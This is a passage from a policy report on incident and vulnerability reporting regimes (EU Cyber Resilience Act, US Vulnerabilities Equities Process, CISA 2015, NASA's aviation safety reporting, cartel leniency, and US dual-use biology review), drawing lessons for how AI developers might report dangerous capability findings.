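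ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. Its final report is due within 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

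The company files all of this through one online platform. The report goes first to a national response team, usually in the country where the company has its main establishment, and to ENISA. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that this wide distribution would give government agencies across Europe access to a running list of unpatched flaws. They feared that hackers would target the list and that governments would use it for surveillance. They asked lawmakers to delay reports until a patch was available and to ban agencies from using the flaws to gather intelligence or launch attacks.

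The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. A popular phone is sold in all 27 EU member states, so a report about it could reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each of these 28 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

The final law adopts some of what the experts wanted. The national team that first receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, for example if the manufacturer says the details are too sensitive, and a 2026 Commission regulation specifies the conditions. Good-faith testing doesn't trigger the duty to report, because only exploitation by a malicious actor counts. But manufacturers must still report before they have a patch, and the law doesn't appear to contain the ban on using reports for intelligence that the experts wanted. Its safeguards mostly control how quickly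 a report spreads between governments, and do much less to control how each government uses it.

The law also does not keep reports away from regulators. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the platform, national teams may share some information with the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act. A manufacturer's own report could therefore help a regulator build a case against it. This risk deters reporting less than it would in a voluntary scheme, because manufacturers have a duty to report, but a company could still be slow to conclude that anyone is exploiting its product.

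The reporting platform is running, as Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published a count of notifications. After less than three months, it is too early to say whether the duty speeds up patches or whether the experts' fears were justified.

### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

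The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the internal procedure the US government uses to decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. It covers flaws that the government's own agencies have found or bought, and companies don't report anything under it. "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved.

Under a charter the White House published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a board of representatives from intelligence, defence, law-enforcement and civilian departments. The NSA provides the secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw and how much damage an attack could do. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and other operations. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must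 reconsider the decision later.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points to loopholes that let the government withhold certain flaws from the board's review. For example, the charter allows this when an agency has promised a supplier not to disclose the flaw. A seller of hacking tools can therefore keep a flaw out of review by requiring that promise in its contract.

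The first public figures cover fiscal year 2023. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. It disclosed 29 of them after their first review. It disclosed the other ten after reconsidering cases from earlier years, so it had probably known about those flaws for some time while users remained exposed. According to the appendix, the number of flaws that vendors have since patched is unknown.

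The figure of 39 is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws the board reviewed, since it could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. According to the text on congress.wiki, the law requires the Director to give the number reviewed to the congressional intelligence committees, but in a classified report. Legislators can therefore check what share of flaws the government discloses, but vendors and the public have to trust them to do so.

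A flaw that a government keeps secret can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Other attackers built the tool into WannaCry and NotPetya, malicious programs that crippled computers around the world. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses these attacks to illustrate what is at stake when the US government exploits flaws. The leak also suggests that a government's store of dangerous AI findings could get out, since even the NSA couldn't keep its tools secret.

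### Legal protection for companies that share threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to encourage companies to share two kinds of information voluntarily: "cyber threat indicators", which range from the address of a malicious server to a method of exploiting a flaw, and the defences that companies use against such threats. The Department of Homeland Security built Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system for exchanging this data in machine-readable form. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the system.

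The Act gives companies that share information broad legal protection. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* lists limits on liability and an exemption from release under freedom-of-information law. A company that shares a document keeps its legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential legal advice from a court. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat data without facing charges of collusion. Regulators may not use what a company shares to take action against its lawful activities, although they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

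Companies must follow the Act's procedures to qualify, and must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The use restriction also has exceptions that let prosecutors use the information in cases involving certain listed crimes.

US prosecutors seem to have rarely, if ever, used information shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as evidence in a criminal case. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), led by the intelligence community's inspector general, found that senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any such case. The Justice Department doesn't count these cases, so the finding relies on the prosecutors' memory. Even so, the department told the inspectors that some companies still feared that cooperating with law enforcement would bring regulatory trouble, or that sharing would raise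 antitrust problems, both of which the Act is meant to prevent.

Participation in the sharing system has fallen steeply. The table gives figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Indicators and defences shared | Participants outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 219 |
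| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The volume of sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, but this is weak evidence against legal protection. Most of the drop came when one federal agency, which had contributed about 9 million items, left the system, and the Act's liability shield was never meant for federal agencies. The 2024 recovery is just as misleading, because most of it came from a single private security platform that joined in March. Without that platform, the public feed would have lost 89% of its contents.

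The number of outside participants is a better guide, and it fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024 while the same protections stayed in force. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. The data also had problems. The Commerce Department found that many indicators lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. One Treasury team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department said companies were tired of the number of indicators.

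The inspector general's office asked 135 participants about the system, and ten private participants said they found it useful, though those who answered may have been the most satisfied. The figures also cover only one channel. Companies share threats by email, in meetings and through industry groups too, so some of those that left may have switched to those channels.

The legal protection that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies has become unreliable. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explained that companies could still share information after that date, but without the Act's protection. Congress revived the Act on 12 November, then extended it again in a law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that this extension applied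 retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that shared information during the gap should therefore be protected, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time.

Another stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act remains in force but will lapse again within days unless Congress acts. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration and 35 business groups want the Act renewed. The groups argue that AI has made fast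 sharing more urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack.

The lapse could have been a natural experiment on whether protection matters. If companies shared much less in October 2025 than in September, the protections had probably encouraged sharing. But the inspectors' figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether sharing fell.

### Lessons for reports on AI

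The American record suggests that legal protection alone may not produce reports, though participation might have fallen further without it. AI developers might respond more strongly to protection, because a dangerous capability finding usually carries far more legal risk than the address of a suspicious server. They could also explain their findings to agency staff in person, so their reports need not lack context. But they would probably lose interest too if the agency gave them nothing useful in return.

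The second lesson is that a recipient that could use the information offensively needs credible limits on what it does with it. An intelligence agency that learned a model was unusually good at finding software flaws might want to use the model before vendors could patch those flaws. In the earlier reporting example, a use restriction reduced the cost of reporting to 18, compared with 20 for staying silent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the agency will exploit the finding in a way that costs the developer 50, perhaps because its customers are among the victims. The expected cost of reporting then rises to 23, and the developer stays silent despite its legal protection.

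A promise not to exploit reports would reassure developers only if someone could detect when it was broken. The 2015 Act is a modest precedent, since inspectors general have checked every two years how agencies used the information companies shared. These checks would be stronger if the Justice Department kept count of those uses. Choosing a civilian agency as the recipient would offer only limited protection unless the law also controlled where the reports went next. In China, a flaw reported to the industry ministry, a civilian agency, can reach an intelligence service in two steps.

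## Lighter penalties for those who report themselves

People who report their own violations risk punishment, whereas companies that share threat data have usually broken no rules. Regulators therefore often promise a lighter penalty to people who come forward. US aviation and competition authorities have done this for decades, and economists have worked out when such promises should succeed.

### Why a smaller but certain penalty works

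Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard economic model of law enforcement. If F is the fine and p is the chance that the authority catches a violator who stays silent, silence costs p·F on average. The authority can offer anyone who reports a certain penalty, R, set slightly lower. The violator reports if

R < p·F

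Suppose the full penalty F is 100 and the probability p of being caught is 0.3. A violator who stays silent faces an expected penalty of 30, so they will report if doing so reduces the penalty to 29. This weakens deterrence only slightly, because the expected penalty for breaking the rule falls from 30 to 29. The only additional violators would be people who expect to gain between 29 and 30 from the violation.

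Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. A cautious violator might even pay 35 to avoid a 30% chance of losing 100, although the expected loss is only 30.

Complete forgiveness would also bring in reports, but anyone could then break the rule, report it and go unpunished. The authority still has to investigate, because a lighter penalty is attractive only while violators who stay silent face a real chance of getting caught.

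The offer fails when p, the chance of discovery, is close to zero. If p is 1%, the expected penalty for silence is only 1, so even complete forgiveness saves the violator just 1. A small legal bill or a little embarrassment would outweigh that. An undisclosed test inside an AI company is usually close to this case, because outsiders don't know the test took place and there is no victim to complain.

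### How pilots came to trust a reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Similarly, if an AI company keeps a dangerous capability finding to itself, other developers get no warning.

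The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains why most aviation organisations opposed it. The FAA could punish the pilots it wanted to hear from, and they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied on near collisions. The FAA had also promised immunity in a near-miss reporting scheme that began in 1968, but it withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

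The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to discipline pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's own programme had already offered to waive discipline, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the increase. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members. Connell, the programme's director, told the pilots' association AOPA that naming NASA in the legal text, rather than an unspecified third party, helped to build trust.

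According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA staff first check whether a report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it, with names attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators. They remove the names from all other reports. An analyst can use the contact details on a strip of the form to ask the reporter questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA doesn't let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

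Returning the strip to the reporter also keeps a dated report from becoming evidence against them, because they hold the only proof of the date and can decide whether to use it.

The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Reporters get a second protection if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it happen. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions hold:

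- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Limiting the waiver to inadvertent violations is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning. The threat of a fine does less to prevent inadvertent violations than to prevent deliberate ones, so waiving the fine for them gives up less deterrence.

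### What the reports can and cannot show

According to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026), NASA's safety reporting system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In one early case, a pilot reported that a controller had cleared a descent to 3,500 feet during a moonless night approach to Las Vegas, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already made a similar report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure without needing to know who either pilot was.

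The reports are much less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong, partly because many incidents go unreported. The FAA warns that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft drops in turbulence. It also warns that some people file reports to reduce their blame for a violation, though it thinks this is becoming rarer. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

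Changes in who reports can be just as misleading. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the early reports but only about 3% of those received in February 2026 (266 of 8,846). Controllers now have a separate reporting programme, so the fall is not evidence that they make fewer mistakes.

Removing identifying details also has a drawback, because it can remove useful information. Until 1995 the database left out the make and model of the aircraft. In a report about AI, defenders may most need to know which model is involved, but naming it would immediately reveal the developer.

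Good reports are also wasted if nobody acts on them. US accident investigators at the NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport before the 2025 collision. The FAA had not analysed the danger sufficiently or acted in time.

The FAA has since extended protection to information that organisations share. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that exempts safety reports and risk assessments from public-records disclosure when industry groups submit them through a joint safety team. The exemption does not cover information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, recklessness or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish findings without names. An AI developer's report would be more like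 an organisation's risk assessment than a pilot's account of a missed instruction. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), another company-level precedent, invites aircraft makers to disclose their own apparent breaches of the rules.

### The race to confess to a cartel

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and cooperate escapes the penalty, while the others can still be punished. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and extended the protection to employees who cooperated.

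Suppose the fine is 100, a two-member cartel will earn each company another 20, and the authorities have no chance of finding it on their own. If each company is sure the other will stay silent, neither confesses. But if one thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner will confess, staying silent has an expected cost of 36, which is 30% of the fine plus the future profit. Confessing first costs it only the 20 in future profit. In laboratory experiments, high fines combined with leniency deterred cartels even when there was no chance of outside detection, because the members distrusted each other.

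It is harder to tell how well leniency works in real markets, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how the number of discovered cartels should change after a successful reform. Discoveries should jump at first, as existing cartels confess or get caught, and later fall below their old level because fewer cartels form. Miller applied the model to every cartel case the US government brought from 1985 to 2005. The results were consistent with the 1993 reform improving both detection and deterrence, and suggested that it had reduced the number of hidden cartels.

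That conclusion depends on the model, since a change in prosecutors' priorities could also alter the number of discoveries. A study of the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme found no evidence that it had made collusion harder, but the data ended in 2003, too soon to capture the effects of an important 2002 revision. Other economists have questioned the common assumption that leniency leaves the rest of enforcement unchanged. An authority busy with confessions may have fewer staff to look for cartels that nobody reports. In some experiments, the cartels that still formed under leniency also charged higher prices.

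The race among cartel members to confess first may be less intense than reported. Many accounts of it come from competition authorities, which want cartel members to distrust each other, and from law firms that advise leniency applicants. Leniency probably makes cartels less stable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Does immunity reward wrongdoing?

Cartel leniency rewards some wrongdoers. A company can profit from a cartel for years and then avoid the fine by confessing a day before its partners. Defenders of leniency accept this because the confession helps the authorities punish the others and makes future cartels riskier to join.

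The same objection nearly ended immunity in aviation. Until 1979, a timely report by one person protected everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA, wanted to abolish immunity and keep only the promise of anonymity. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he argued. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank report forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

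The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and Congressman John Burton attributed about 28% of the blocked actions to its failure to ask in time. Eisenbraun also cites an estimate that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters.

Under the eventual compromise, the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record what it found. Pilots' groups had warned that weakening immunity would damage the system. Reporting has since grown greatly, so the narrower protection was evidently enough to keep people reporting, although more flights and easier filing may explain much of the growth.

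A company might also abuse immunity by putting every damaging document into a report and arguing that prosecutors could never use any of them. The standard reply is that protection covers only the report. Prosecutors can't use the report, but they can still obtain the original emails and test logs by other means and punish the company for its conduct. Aviation follows this principle only in part, because the waiver also spares some violators the penalty for their conduct.

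The FAA's ban on using information "derived" from a report is harder to apply. A prosecutor who finds an incriminating email might have to prove that the report did not lead to it. Keeping reports away from enforcement staff, as NASA does, helps settle such disputes, because staff who never saw a report could not have used it to find evidence.

### What leniency could offer AI developers

Having a model with a dangerous capability is usually not an offence. A developer that has broken no rule faces no fine, so leniency does nothing to offset the delay and bad publicity that a report may bring.

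Some findings involve a possible violation. A developer might learn after release that its model has an ability for which it had promised extra safeguards in its safety framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of a similar lapse under SB 53. A waiver like aviation's would suit honest mistakes that a developer reports promptly. However, a federal agency's promise to waive penalties would protect developers much less if state attorneys general could still penalize them for the same mistake.

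To have a penalty they can reduce, lawmakers could require developers to report dangerous findings, and fine those who come forward late less than those whom investigators catch. But even a large fine would have little effect if the authorities had almost no chance of discovering a hidden result.

Employees could raise that chance. If 20 people know about a finding and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the agency, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. If only five know, it falls below 10%. A developer that wanted to hide the finding would therefore have a reason to keep it from more of its staff, including people who could help make the model safer. Outside evaluators who ran the tests are harder to exclude, but a developer can require them by contract to keep the finding secret, unless the law overrides such terms.

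Unlike cartel members, employees and evaluators usually face no fine themselves, so immunity from fines gives them no reason to report. They would need protection from dismissal and lawsuits, and perhaps a reward. The aviation system suits them better than it suits companies, because it takes reports from individuals who saw something go wrong. NASA warns that organisations running their own reporting programmes may suppress information that embarrasses them or helps competitors, so employees would need a way to report outside the company.

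Rival developers that find the same capability are even less like a cartel. Cartel members know who could reveal their shared secret, but a developer may not know that a competitor has reached the same result. One developer's report would expose another only if the agency then asked every developer whether it had seen the same capability. If a false answer carried a serious penalty, each developer would have to worry that it could be questioned because of a competitor's report.

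An AI agency should protect more than the first developer to report a dangerous capability. A second confession may add little to a cartel case, but defenders would learn from a second report that the capability is spreading. Since 1979, each person who wants the waiver in aviation has had to file separately, which Eisenbraun expected to produce more accounts of the same incident. An AI agency could likewise protect every developer that reports by a short deadline. As in aviation, the deadline could run from when the developer should have known of the danger, so that a developer could not postpone it by skipping an obvious test. The agency would have to specify in advance which tests it considers obvious.

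## Review of dangerous biological research

Biologists who study dangerous germs usually break no rules, so they gain nothing from a promise of lighter penalties. Many of them need public grants, however, and the US government requires grant recipients to say in advance when an experiment could be dangerous. It has focused mainly on "dual-use research of concern", which is done for good purposes but has results that could be directly misused to cause serious harm. The present system grew out of a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011, when the government tried and failed to restrict the details to vetted readers. In 2025, Microsoft researchers succeeded in placing similar restrictions on a finding about AI.

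### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

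Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found evidence that H5N1 bird flu might be able to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. In 2011 Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*. Health officials could use the findings as a warning that a pandemic was possible, but the methods might also help someone start one. The NIH did not realise that the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their papers.

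Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only advise, what the journals should do. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. The journals could print the general conclusions but should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board also urged the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. This is managed access, in which the general result is public but only vetted people receive the sensitive details, under stated conditions.

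Like a patent under the enablement requirement, a scientific paper is supposed to give enough detail for others to repeat the work. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records that Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, argued that removing key methods prevents proper peer review and stops others from building on the result. He also doubted that a university or public health laboratory could keep restricted information confidential.

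Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that both journals' editors would delay their decision until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the missing details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment, but the pause lasted a year.

### Why nobody could run the list of readers

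In December 2011 officials said they would try to build a secure system for sharing the details of the bird flu studies. By late March they had given up. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the board had been told that this was impossible "due to various legal and security impediments" (GBH, *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo*, 2012).

One impediment was export law, which restricts sharing weapons-related information with foreigners as well as shipping equipment. The law exempts basic research only while researchers share it openly, so the two groups lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to restrict their papers. The government then needed American and Dutch export licences to let foreign experts at the board's March meeting read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies. The law had made it easier to publish the research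 than to share it with a few trusted people. The Invention Secrecy Act has a similar flaw, since it can make publishing an invention safer than applying for a patent.

The system also lacked an agency to run it. Kenneth Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". According to Gottron and Shea, such an agency would have had to store the information, judge each present and future applicant, decide how to punish anyone who passed the details on, and deal with new papers that built on the restricted ones.

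Restriction threatened international cooperation too. In 2011, after years of argument, countries had agreed to share samples of flu viruses in return for a share of the research's benefits. In February 2012, a group of experts convened by the WHO recommended full publication and warned that countries might send fewer samples if only selected readers received the results. This was a serious objection, because health agencies need the samples to spot a dangerous strain early.

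### The vote of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving and received a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable near-term misuse of the research, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could improve monitoring of wild strains. The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They also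 doubted the benefit to monitoring, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

By the time of the vote, the board had only two practical choices, to publish everything or to publish nothing, and according to GBH's report this was one big reason for the reversal. The vote did not mean that the board thought restricted access was unnecessary. The same document that recommended publication said that the need for a way to share sensitive findings selectively "has never been more apparent". Some of the 12 might well have preferred managed access if it had been available.

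*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June. *Nature* announced that it would not consider redacting papers or limiting who could read them, but Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, called for an international system that would give restricted details to people with a need to know.

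### Funding as the lever

The dispute had shown that review should start before a paper is finished. The government's new policy, dated 28 March 2012, therefore started review with the grant. A government can attach conditions to its funding, but ordering a private scientist not to publish would raise constitutional problems, as the NSA found with cryptographers.

The 2012 policy covered research with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If a project met both tests, the funding agency judged whether it was dual-use research of concern. If so, the agency worked with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include how to publish the work. An agency that was still worried could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it.

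NIH first applied the policy to 785 projects that used the listed agents. It designated ten of them, or 1.3%, seven of which involved flu. Gottron and Shea warn that a reviewer who clears almost every file may start to expect the next one to be harmless.

Later policies changed which research was covered and who reviewed it. Epstein (2025) traces these changes up to 2024 in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

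| Policy | Research covered | Reviewer | Strongest sanction or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents, seven types of effect | The funding agency | End of funding |
| 2017 health department framework | Pathogens enhanced so that they could cause a pandemic | A panel above the funding agency | Refusal of funding |
| 2024 | Broader versions of both groups | Institution, agency and, for pandemic risks, the department | Refusal of funding |
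| 2026 | Any biological agent, seven types of effect | Institution, then one independent national body | Funding ban, and up to five years without federal life-science money |

The 2017 framework followed a funding pause that began in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It moved the decision to a level above the agency that wanted to fund the work, because a funder may be reluctant to find fault with its own project.

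Each policy had to define dangerous research before anyone had done it. The usual wording covered results that experts could "reasonably anticipate". Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance, since otherwise there would be no reason to do it. Epstein replies that a review meant to prevent harm cannot wait until the experiment is over. The 2024 policy set the standard at a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. This seems workable, though it leaves much to argue about in individual cases.

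NIH used a more precise trigger in a grant for coronavirus research that included work in Wuhan. The researchers had to stop and report it if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. A numerical threshold agreed beforehand leaves less to the judgement of someone who wants the work to continue, but it misses any danger that the people who set it didn't think to measure.

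### From the 2024 policy to a funding ban

The 2024 policy merged the earlier rules and removed an exemption for vaccine development and disease surveillance. It also dropped the principle Epstein considers most important, that scientists should not build a pandemic pathogen unless something like it could credibly cause a pandemic anyway. Without that principle, a researcher could justify almost any risk by arguing that the knowledge gained might be useful one day.

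The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Just before then, President Trump signed an executive order suspending funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and directing officials to replace the policy. Officials missed their 2025 deadlines (Reason, 2025).

The United States Government (2026) finally issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven effects, such as bringing back an extinct pathogen. Research that only might produce such an effect can still receive funding after review.

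Researchers must now state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether their project could fall under the policy. If it could, they and a review group at their institution first analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited effects. A single independent national body then reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations without revealing sensitive details.

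If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding for failing to recognise and report such research, and can be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy's only reward for an honest report is escaping that penalty. Suppose a laboratory would lose 40 units of value by stopping a project and 100 by losing its federal money. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that the policy doesn't apply to them. If audits were the only way to discover a hidden result, and always worked, the laboratory would lose 25 units on average by staying silent and 40 by reporting. The chance that colleagues might talk raises the expected loss from silence, and a promise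 to help honest reporters continue with safer work would reduce the loss from reporting.

The new system was not yet complete in early December 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review groups. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

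In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the government does not intend to impede research or publication. For papers, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts.

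### Private laboratories and AI models

Conditions on federal funding don't bind people who don't take the money. A university that receives federal life-science funds must report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects once a year, even when someone else pays for them, and the government will treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate. But a company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. It risks losing eligibility for future federal money, but that is a weak deterrent if it never planned to apply.

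The gap in oversight of research without federal funding could be large. Gottron and Shea cite figures showing that the federal government paid for about 53% of basic research and 42% of applied research in the United States in 2009, across all fields. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the 2025 order called for a strategy from the White House science office on research without federal funding. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such work would take a new law.

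AI falls mostly outside the policy as well. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains permitted unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory with federal money. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in the computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

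A frontier developer that finds its chatbot can guide a novice towards a pathogen does not have to report it under this system, because the developer has used its own money and worked only on a computer. The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, but the policy imposes no duty when a private company creates one.

### How often review changed anything

Reviews of finished papers have seldom prevented publication. Harris (2016), a researcher on arms control, told a National Academies committee that the government had sent only six manuscripts to the biosecurity board in more than a decade. These included the two bird flu papers and two on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The board recommended publishing the 1918 papers with more explanation of their benefits to public health.

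Harris knew of only two papers that journals had rejected because editors and authors could not agree on removing sensitive information. One described how a smallpox virus might escape diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers of dual-use concern in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none over the risk.

Redaction worked at least once. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin after the authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence, because the available antitoxins did not work against the new type. Other scientists learned that the toxin existed without receiving the most dangerous detail. A single sequence is easier to remove than the methods of a whole experiment.

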